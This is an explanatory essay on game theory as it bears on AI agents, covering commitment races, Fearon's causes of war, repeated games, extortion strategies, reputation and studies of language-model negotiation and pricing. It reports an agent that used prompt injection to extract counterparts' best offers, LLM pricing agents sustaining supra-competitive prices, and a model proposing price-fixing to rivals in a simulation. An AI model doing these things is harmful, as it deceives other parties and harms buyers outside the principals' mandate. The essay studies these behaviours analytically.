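This is another game of chicken. If the other driver binds with probability q, binding is worth 4(1 − q) and waiting is worth 2q + 2.7(1 − q), and the two are equal when q is 0.4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver binds with probability 0.4, so both bind 16% of the time. Their average payoff falls from 2.7 to 2.4, and the chance of a crash rises from 11% to 20%. A driver benefits from being the only one who can bind, but here both drivers would be better off if neither could.

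If one driver throws away the steering wheel first and the other sees it in time, they don't crash. If the other doesn't see it in time, the first driver has gained nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling noted that being out of reach can therefore be an advantage, since a threat has no effect on someone who cannot receive it. He also noted that a negotiator can bind himself by sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change, as long as the other side can see that they are. Software can follow such instructions without fatigue or fear.

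Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) describes a further danger. If the first player to commit wins, each player wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before learning what the others want or have already done. Learning can even be harmful, because a player who sees an opponent's commitment has a reason to give in to it. Players may therefore commit hastily to demands that they would have recognised as incompatible with a little more thought. AI agents could make this worse by committing within milliseconds. Principals could require them to wait, but a principal who does this alone lets the other side commit first.

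### Why rational parties fight

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) applies both ideas to conflict. He starts from the premise that fighting wastes something both sides could have divided. For example, states A and B might dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side loses 10 in costs. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. A theory of rational conflict has to explain why the parties don't settle, whether they are in a war, a strike or a lawsuit.

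Fearon's first main cause is private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose B may secretly be strong, in which case A's chance of winning is only 30% and war is worth 60 to B and 20 to A. A makes a final offer. If A offers B 60, B accepts either way, and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, only a weak B accepts, and A keeps 70. When A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong, the lower offer is worth an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 to A, compared with 40 for the higher offer. A therefore makes the lower offer and runs a 20% risk of war. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement to get 60 instead of 30.

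The second main cause, a commitment problem, can lead to war even when neither side has private information. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 10 and settle who gets all the income. A's chance of winning is 60% now but will be 90% from next year. Dividing the income 60 to 40 every year would give A 600 and B 400, while fighting now would give them an expected 590 and 390. But next year, B could expect only 80 from fighting over the remaining 900, so A could force B to accept about that much for the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B all of the first year's income, B could count on only about 180. B therefore attacks now, although A would gladly promise to keep to the 60–40 division if B could believe it.

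### What proof and commitment would change

AI agents might avoid these failures if they could prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises. In the first of Fearon's examples, a strong B would prove its strength, A would infer that a B without proof was weak, and each type of B would get an offer it could accept.

A weak state can lose out when strong states can prove their strength. If A had thought B more than 60% likely to be strong, A would have offered 60 to be safe, and a weak B would have received it too. Once strong states can prove their strength, a weak B gets only 30. Some information, such as a plan for a surprise attack, loses its value when the other side sees it. Showing the other side an agent's instructions proves only what its principal wrote. To escape Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, a trader would need evidence of what the deal is really worth, such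 as audited costs or a rival's written offer.

The ability to commit would solve the problem in Fearon's second example, because A could bind itself to the 60–40 division for all ten years. But it also makes threats more dangerous. For example, an attacker might demand 5 units to refrain from causing 10 units of damage, which would cost the attacker 1 to inflict. Without commitment, the threat isn't credible, because the attacker would rather save the cost if the target refuses. If the attacker can commit to carrying out the threat, the target does better to pay. The target could commit in advance never to pay, which would make threats pointless if the attacker knew about it. But if both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the attacker carries out the threat, which neither of them wanted.

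Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals to limit the harm from threats. Before any threat arises, a principal gives its agent an additional, harmless outcome to avoid and makes the agent treat it as seriously as real damage. Baumann's example is the creation of a platinum sphere of one exact, arbitrary size. An attacker can then threaten to make the sphere instead of causing real damage, and the agent responds just as it would have to the original threat.

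Suppose the agent gives in 80% of the time, and making the sphere costs the attacker 1, the same as doing the original damage. The attacker's average gain is 3.8 in either case. The principal's average loss falls from 6 to 4, because carrying out the threat now does no real damage. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) call such changes safe Pareto improvements. Principals change their agents' instructions so that each principal does at least as well as under the original ones, without having to predict how the agents will bargain.

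The proposal doesn't reduce extortion, since the agent still gives in as often as before. It also works only if the attacker chooses to threaten the sphere. For that, the attacker must be able to see that the surrogate goal is real, and must find threats against it at least as profitable as threats against what the principal values. This is hard to guarantee, because the principal has a reason to cheat. An agent that secretly cared less about spheres could refuse more often without risking anything the principal values. An attacker who suspects this will go back to threatening what the principal does value.

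### Impasses in 180,000 negotiations

The chair came from a competition in which people around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal PNAS in June 2026. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the instructions were the main difference between them. There were 254 agents in a preliminary round and 197 in the final one. Every agent met every other in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations:

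| Exercise | Negotiations | Ended in a deal | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 64,262 | 75% | 9%, 96% |
| Used chair | 38,612 | 68% | 40%, 86% |
| Employment contract | 38,612 | 69% | 44%, 84% |
| Rental contract | 38,612 | 63% | 39%, 87% |

About 30% of all negotiations failed. In the employment exercise, a pair that agreed earned about 4,290 points together, while a pair that failed to agree got 1,000. The deals differed little in joint value, so the agents lost far more by failing to agree than by agreeing on inferior terms.

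Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the employment exercise, agents whose instructions were rated 50 points warmer earned about 110 more points on average. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned about 33 fewer. Warmer agents conceded slightly more but gained overall because they reached agreement more often.

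Ruthlessness is harder to assess. MIT Sloan's account describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to lie, threaten and never settle. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and its frequent impasses also kept it from claiming much value. But dominance had no statistically significant effect on the deal rate in any of the exercises, and more dominant agents got better prices in the chair exercise. The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, so its coldness may have been the problem. Therapist 2.0, which scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, did well at reaching deals and claiming value.

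These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had earlier found that a model could win more often against another by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. That is compatible with the later result, since a tactic can help an agent beat its partner while reducing their combined gain.

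The transcripts suggest that private information was not the only obstacle. In one, the buyer disclosed that the shop charged $120 for the chair, and the seller later disclosed that the shop would pay only $40 for it. The buyer eventually offered $120, but the seller refused anything below $140, and the buyer left. Each side knew the other's alternative, but the negotiation still failed because the seller insisted on more than the shop charged.

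Another agent, Inject+Voss, shows how one-sided disclosure can hurt the side that discloses. It asked its counterparts to list their successive offers, ending with their best one, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". One buyer of the chair listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted the $120, so the two reached a deal, but Inject+Voss, as the seller, took the entire $80 surplus. This trick, a form of prompt injection, earned the agent second place for value claimed, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12%.

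Between the two rounds, participants learned how their agents had performed. On average, the 157 who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant for the second round. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as a reason. The shift resembles a mild form of the race to commit, in which each principal tries to send a tougher negotiator than the rest. However, colder agents tended to reach fewer deals.

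### Agents in markets

A high deal rate does not always benefit the principals, because it also counts deals that serve them badly. In another transcript, Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 and added a small cushion. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to the buyer, he would have done better at the shop. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a costlier error in a study of retail price negotiations between agents. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

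The same study found that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. That loss is modest on one purchase but would add up for someone who delegated all their shopping. This difference also gives each side a reason to pay for a better agent, even if the improvement only moves money from one principal to the other. Some agents may already bargain better than trained people. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* claims that its agents outperform trained Yale MBAs.

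Negotiation between isolated pairs also leaves out the rivals that a real market usually has. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) simulates a freight market in which a language model competes with three other negotiators on its own side and faces four on the other. It tests nine models with up to 70 billion parameters as both carriers and shippers. Each model receives its exact price limits, and software enforces the rules on legal offers. Such safeguards could prevent purchases like the $900 iPhone if the principal's budget were one of the limits. A model that repeatedly takes longer than 90 seconds to respond forfeits the day's negotiation, so its match rate reflects its speed as well as its bargaining.

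## Repeated play with the same partner

If Bill and Rose expect to meet again, keeping a cap now can leave Bill worse off later. Suppose that after every round they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that each remembers what the other did. They then play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and five if it is 0.8.

### Grim trigger

The simplest strategy that makes use of future rounds is called grim trigger. A player who follows it cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. If Rose plays grim trigger, Bill has two plans to compare. He receives a later payoff only if the game lasts that long, so he multiplies it by the chance that it does.

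- Cooperating in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting immediately is worth T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With Bill's payoffs, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting about 3.3. Bill gains nothing by waiting a few rounds before he defects, because he faces the same comparison every round.

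Rose's threat is credible in the sense that once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. But both would gain if they went back to cooperating. If Bill expects Rose to agree to that, her threat no longer deters him.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can enforce much more than steady cooperation, because the players can settle on any pattern of play and treat every departure from it as a defection. The folk theorem states that some equilibrium of the repeated game yields any average payoffs the players could produce together, as long as δ is high enough and each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

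Bill and Rose can each secure 1 by always defecting, so all of these patterns are equilibria when δ is high enough:

| Pattern | Bill's average | Rose's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Rose always cooperates, Bill defects in two rounds out of five | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Both cooperate in one round out of ten | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

In the second pattern, Rose puts up with regular exploitation because she would get only 1 if she protested. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) call the theory of repeated games a theory of existence rather than selection, because it identifies which outcomes players could sustain but doesn't predict what they will do.

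Repetition therefore turns a problem of temptation into one of assurance. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection before play begins, with δ = 0.8. Two grim players get 10 each, and two defectors get 5 each. If a grim player meets a defector, the defector gets 7 and the grim player gets 4. These payoffs form a stag hunt. Grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other will choose it with probability of at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/4 here. At δ = 0.5 the required probability is 1, so any doubt about the other player prevents cooperation. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant only when δ is above 2/3. In a 2018 survey of experiments with people, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that this stricter condition predicts cooperation better than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does.

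Repetition considerably increases cooperation among language models but does not make it complete. Tewolde and colleagues found that, at δ = 0.8, repetition moved average payoffs 59% of the way from the level under universal defection to the level under universal cooperation.

### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. Suppose Bill and Rose know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there is no later round to influence, so both defect. In the ninth, they know that both will defect in the tenth whatever they do now, so both defect again. The same argument applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves them with 10 each instead of 20.

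Backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other will reason the same way at every step. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore much of the cooperation. Suppose Rose thinks there is a chance q that Bill plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and that otherwise he will always defect. She could cooperate until he defects, and defect in the tenth round in any case, or she could defect throughout.

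| Rose's total over ten rounds | Bill plays tit-for-tat | Bill always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 21 | 9 |
| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

Cooperating first risks 1 to gain 9, so it is better whenever q is above 1/10. In a game of N rounds, the threshold is 1/N.

A selfish Bill can take advantage of this doubt. As long as he cooperates, Rose can't rule out that he is a tit-for-tat player, so he has a reason to imitate one until the end is near. Kreps and colleagues proved that for any given level of doubt, the number of rounds in which someone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is, so the players cooperate in most rounds of a long game. People behave roughly this way in experiments cited by Affonso, where cooperation declines over a known number of rounds, usually to between 10% and 20% in the last round.

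### Tit-for-tat and the cost of errors

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists and others to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program in the first tournament and won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

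Tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead of its partner. It won Axelrod's tournaments by getting many different programs to cooperate, while more aggressive entries dragged one another into mutual defection. Axelrod concluded that a successful program is never the first to defect, punishes defection promptly, forgives afterwards and is easy for others to understand.

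The ranking also depended on which programs took part. A more tolerant rule that retaliates only after two consecutive defections would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, other programs exploited its tolerance and it finished 24th.

Axelrod's programs always carried out the action they chose. Tit-for-tat does much worse when players make mistakes. Suppose Bill and Rose both play it and Bill defects once by accident. In the next round, Rose copies his defection while Bill copies her earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns exploiting each other, for an average payoff of 1.5 each per round, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection.

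Over a long enough period, the four combinations of actions become equally common, so each player averages

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5,

compared with 2 without errors. Making errors rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because rare errors end feuds as seldom as they start them. It only delays the damage. If each player errs in one round out of a hundred, the first error comes after about 50 rounds. Grim trigger is even more fragile, since one accident ends cooperation for good and the average falls to about 1.

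Two kinds of strategy recover better:

- **Generous tit-for-tat** sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it forgives a third of the time, an accident leads to two acts of retaliation on average before cooperation resumes. If it forgives a tenth of the time, it leads to nine. But a partner who always defects would average 1 + 2g against a player who forgives with probability g, so forgiving more than half the time would make constant defection pay better than cooperation.
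- **Pavlov**, or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates when both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accident, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. Pavlov's weakness is that it keeps giving a constant defector another chance. With Bill and Rose's payoffs, such a defector averages 2, exactly as much as from cooperating.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a simple strategy can force an unequal division on a sensible opponent, which most researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. Their general proof uses determinants, but the arithmetic is easy in Bill and Rose's game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

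Suppose Bill cooperates with probability 0.8 after Rose has cooperated and never after she has defected. If Rose cooperates in a share x of the rounds, Bill cooperates in 0.8x of them. Over a long game, their averages are

- Rose: 1 − x + 2(0.8x) = 1 + 0.6x
- Bill: 1 − 0.8x + 2x = 1 + 1.2x

Bill's gain over mutual defection is twice Rose's, whatever pattern she follows. If she looks for the most profitable response, she will cooperate every time and get 1.6, while he gets 2.2. An agent in Rose's position that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns most will also end up cooperating every time.

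Rose can resist only by giving up some of her own payoff. If she defects until Bill offers equal terms, she loses 0.6 a round and he loses 1.2. This works only if Bill gives way before she does, as in the game of chicken. If both players are extortionists, they end up defecting and get 1 each. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, people who faced extortionate programs often refused to cooperate fully, even though refusing cost them money. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than generous programs did.

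### How 25 language models play

Affonso's study, a single-author preprint from April 2026, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons game. Most last ten rounds, and the prompt includes that number, so backward induction predicts no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rates, which range from 1.5% to 71.5%, are averages over all ten games.

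Successive generations of small models moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google:

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Cooperation fell eightfold among OpenAI's Mini models. Affonso describes the decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. The larger models don't follow the same trends. OpenAI's rate rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and its small Haiku model cooperated about 40% of the time with or without extended thinking.

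The models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of scripted strategies, with five trials for each pairing. Nine larger models played only the scripts, once each. Most models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5's only 50%. If Haiku had responded to each move as it did but faced the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. Opus's rate was 68%, so the difference in opponents may account for almost half of the gap. But Opus caused some of that difference itself, because it always cooperated first and many of the scripts return cooperation.

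Affonso identifies three patterns of play near the end, although some models fall between them:

| Cooperation rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

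Opus kept cooperating in the last round, when nobody could punish defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the ninth round and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

Affonso suggests that models like Opus value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction. Opus may also have been reciprocating as usual and ignoring the approaching end. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 4.5% after a defection, and its cooperation rate barely changed between the ninth and tenth rounds, as expected of a tit-for-tat player. Sonnet 4.5 seems unlikely to have a fixed attachment to cooperation, because it almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points.

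Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player builds a reputation and then exploits it. The two are similar, but defecting in the final round takes only one step of reasoning. Full backward induction, assuming the opponent reasons the same way, would have led to defection from the start.

The response rates also suggest how well these models would cope with errors. If two copies of Opus followed its average rates in every round of a very long game, each would end up cooperating only about 38% of the time, because Opus occasionally defects unprovoked and even more rarely forgives a defection. If they forgave a third of defections, they would cooperate about 82% of the time. These figures are only projections, since the larger models did not play one another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent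 cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected, so it slightly rewarded defection.

### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

In the games discussed so far, more cooperation was better because only the players' payoffs were at stake. When competing sellers cooperate, they harm outsiders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion among AI agents as undesired cooperation.

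Suppose several firms sell identical goods that cost 2 each to make, and buyers want 10 − p units in total at a price of p. Competition pushes the price down to 2, where buyers take 8 units and gain 32. If every firm charges 6 instead, they sell 4 units in total and their combined profit rises from 0 to 16, but the buyers' gain falls to 8, a loss of 24.

The same logic that sustains cooperation between Bill and Rose can sustain the high price. With n equal firms, each earns 16/n per round. A firm that charges slightly less than 6 takes the whole market and earns almost 16, but if the others respond by competing, it earns nothing afterwards. Putting T = 16, R = 16/n and P = 0 into the condition for grim trigger gives

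δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two firms, 3/4 for four and 9/10 for ten, so collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. In a market, δ also reflects how much a firm values the next round's profit compared with this one's. If software changes prices every hour, the next round is only an hour away, so δ is very close to 1 and even ten firms can easily meet the condition. The firms don't have to communicate to sustain collusion, whereas antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

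Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could come to collude on prices unaided. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. Two Q-learners in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, its rival punished it by lowering prices too, and then both returned to the high price.

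Later researchers questioned how general this was. Some found that prices can stay high merely because programs explore too few alternatives, so they never discover that a lower price would earn more. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Evidence from real markets is more worrying. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

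### Language models that set prices

In 2024, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination, yet prices soon rose above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the subject of that study "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning high prices set by algorithms that no one designed to collude.

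Lee extended the market to four firms, using each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits. It also knew that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 2.05. In these markets, the same model ran all four firms, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each:

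| Model | Average price | Share of the extra profit from full collusion | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano's negative score reflects overpricing rather than competition. In most runs, its firms' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which left both the firms and the remaining buyers worse off than under full collusion.

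Whether the Claude and Gemini firms colluded depends on what kept their prices up. Under Lee's demand formula, a firm that undercuts three rivals at the collusive price can raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.35 for one round. If the others then compete, it earns 0.08 per round. A threat of permanent competition would therefore deter undercutting when δ is above about 0.56. The threshold is below 3/4 because the products differ, so an undercutter does not win every customer.

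The agents made little use of such a threat, at least once prices had settled. Across all the markets, after round 30, Claude firms cut their prices after only 18% of new undercuts and Gemini firms after 22%. The high prices may have persisted mainly because few firms tried undercutting, unlike the pattern of punishment and return that Calvano and colleagues observed. But both models had responded to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds, so the agents could have learned then that undercutting provokes a response.

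Their starting prices also mattered. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the collusive price. Prices then fell until the firms stopped adjusting them, except in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where prices stayed at 3.00 and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents in those runs still described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can also end up with high prices by optimising against a wrong model of demand.

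Real competitors may well use different models, so Lee also mixed them. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini firms earned 92% of the extra profit from full collusion, while markets with one firm of each kind earned 2%. Gemini tended to keep prices high, but its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the profit, so the firm that does most to raise prices may not benefit most. The effects of mixing on the overall level of collusion are less certain, since none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

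Bichler and colleagues found that how a company sets up the same kind of agent can determine whether it competes or keeps prices high. Agents that set a price every round and saw all their rival's past prices sustained high prices against copies of themselves, even when the cheaper seller took the whole market. Agents that saw only summaries of past results and chose a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. Changing only the form of the answer, from a single price to a range with probabilities, made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, although each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely.

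This fits the theory, because firms can punish undercutting only if they can detect it. The agents' written plans fit it too. Agents with the full record often reasoned that an undercut could lead the rival to lower its prices in future, and they sometimes rejected a profitable undercut for that reason. Grim trigger relies on the same kind of calculation. Such explanations may not reveal what produced a choice, and Bichler and colleagues treat them with caution. They also avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

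A high price can also collapse when a rival learns quickly. One algorithm used the visible prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. It stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the two firms' combined profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

The number of firms matters roughly as the formula suggests. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran markets of patient agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ten times for each market size. Sustained collusion began after about 195 rounds on average with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five, it never appeared within 1,000 rounds. However, the formula concerns whether firms can sustain collusion, not how long they take to reach it. The choice of model also matters at least as much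 as the number of firms. Lee's markets of four Claude firms settled on a high price within 10 to 15 rounds.

Agents that can talk to their competitors may collude explicitly as well as tacitly. In February 2026, the evaluation company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run simulated vending-machine businesses. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A single case in a simulation does not show how often this would happen, but an explicit proposal to fix prices is much closer to the kind of agreement antitrust law targets than anything in Lee's markets, where the agents could not communicate.

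## Changing partners, reputation and selection

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat work for Bill and Rose because each will probably face the other again. Suppose instead they belong to a group of 100 people who pair off at random every round, still with a continuation probability of 0.8. If Bill keeps his cap when he meets Rose, he gains 1. Only Rose has a reason to retaliate, and Bill has only about a 4% chance of facing her again in the four more rounds he can expect. Her retaliation would reduce his payoff by 2, so his expected loss is about 0.08.

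Rose could retaliate against everyone she meets from then on. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that defection would then spread from person to person until it reached Bill, and that this prospect can keep a small, patient group cooperating. But one accidental defection would spread the same way.

### Reputation in place of retaliation

If other people find out what Bill did to Rose, they can refuse to cooperate with him on her behalf. This is called indirect reciprocity. It relies on a group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity relies on each player's own memories of a partner (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*).

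The standard model comes from Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). In each round, players form random pairs of a donor and a recipient. If the donor helps, the donor loses c and the recipient gains b. The donor can also refuse. In Bill and Rose's game, c = 1 and b = 2. In the simplest version, a player has a good image if they helped the last time they were a donor, and a bad image if they refused. Each player knows the image of a share q of the others. Players called discriminators help everyone except those they know to have a bad image.

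Suppose everyone is a discriminator except one defector. The discriminators get R from each other. The defector gets T from partners who don't know his record and P from those who do, according to the payoff table in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. His average is (1 − q)T + qP, which is less than R if

q > (T − R) / (T − P) = c/b.

For Bill and Rose's payoffs, this threshold is 1/2. The condition for grim trigger uses the same fraction, but applies it to the chance that Bill meets the same partner again rather than the chance that a partner knows his record.

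In Nowak and Sigmund's full model, discriminators can resist defectors only if they know enough records and the average number of rounds is above (bq + c)/(bq − c). The number of rounds matters because everyone begins with a good image, so even discriminators who know a defector's record will help him until he first refuses someone. With Bill and Rose's payoffs, the average must be above three rounds if everyone knows every record, about four if q is 0.8, and eleven if q is 0.6.

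It is harder to keep track of everyone in a larger group. In one set of simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten randomly chosen players observed each act, whatever the size of the group. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Software could make records much easier to share. However, if an agent can take a new name after each defection, q is zero, and discriminators in these models will keep helping it because they give strangers the benefit of the doubt. A record protects others only if it is attached to something hard to replace, such as the verified identity of the agent's principal.

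### Telling punishment from free riding

Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring rule records only whether a donor helped. If Bill refuses to help Dan, a known defector, he is doing what indirect reciprocity requires, but his record then looks the same as Dan's.

A formula from Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, shows why this undermines the rule. A donor does better to help if

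(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × V > c,

where V is the long-run value of having a good reputation. When players help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and a donor's own past does not affect how others judge the latest act, V is equal to b. Under image scoring, helping guarantees a good reputation and refusing guarantees a bad one, whoever the recipient is. The left side is therefore 2 even when the recipient is Dan. Bill does better to help him, and so does everyone else, so nobody punishes defectors.

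Mistakes cause further damage. If Bill refuses to help someone by accident, he gets a bad image, and so does the next person who refuses him, and then whoever refuses that person. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites theoretical work in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable when players sometimes failed to carry out their intentions.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for better rules in 2004. They allowed a judgement to depend on what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. With two possible values for each, there are 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustained high levels of cooperation despite errors and could not be displaced by a rare alternative. They agree on the following points:

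| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | What the donor does | New reputation after helping | New reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | helps | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | refuses | varies | good |
| Bad | Good | helps | good | bad |
| Bad | Bad | varies | varies | varies |

The second row solves Bill's problem with Dan, because Bill can refuse to help him and keep his good reputation. Bill therefore gains nothing by giving up 1 to help a defector. Under the third row, Dan can restore his own reputation by helping someone with a good reputation.

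Under stern judging, one of the eight, helping a bad recipient also gives the donor a bad reputation. The verdict doesn't depend on the donor's past, so V is still 2 with Bill and Rose's payoffs. If the group reaches the wrong verdict with probability μ, the difference in the formula shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2μ. Helping a good recipient remains worthwhile as long as 2(1 − 2μ) > 1, which means that the group must be wrong less than a quarter of the time.

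This tolerance depends on everyone sharing a verdict, even a wrong one. If Rose thinks Dan is good and Bill thinks he is bad, Rose will see Bill's refusal to help Dan as free riding, while Bill sees it as punishment. They then disagree about Bill as well as Dan. The leading eight are fragile when information is private and unreliable. As a remedy, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes replacing the simple good or bad verdict with graded scores.

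People may not follow the second row either. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports scenario experiments in which participants judged a refusal to help a bad person as neither good nor bad. Under the leading eight, such a refusal is good.

### The replicator equation

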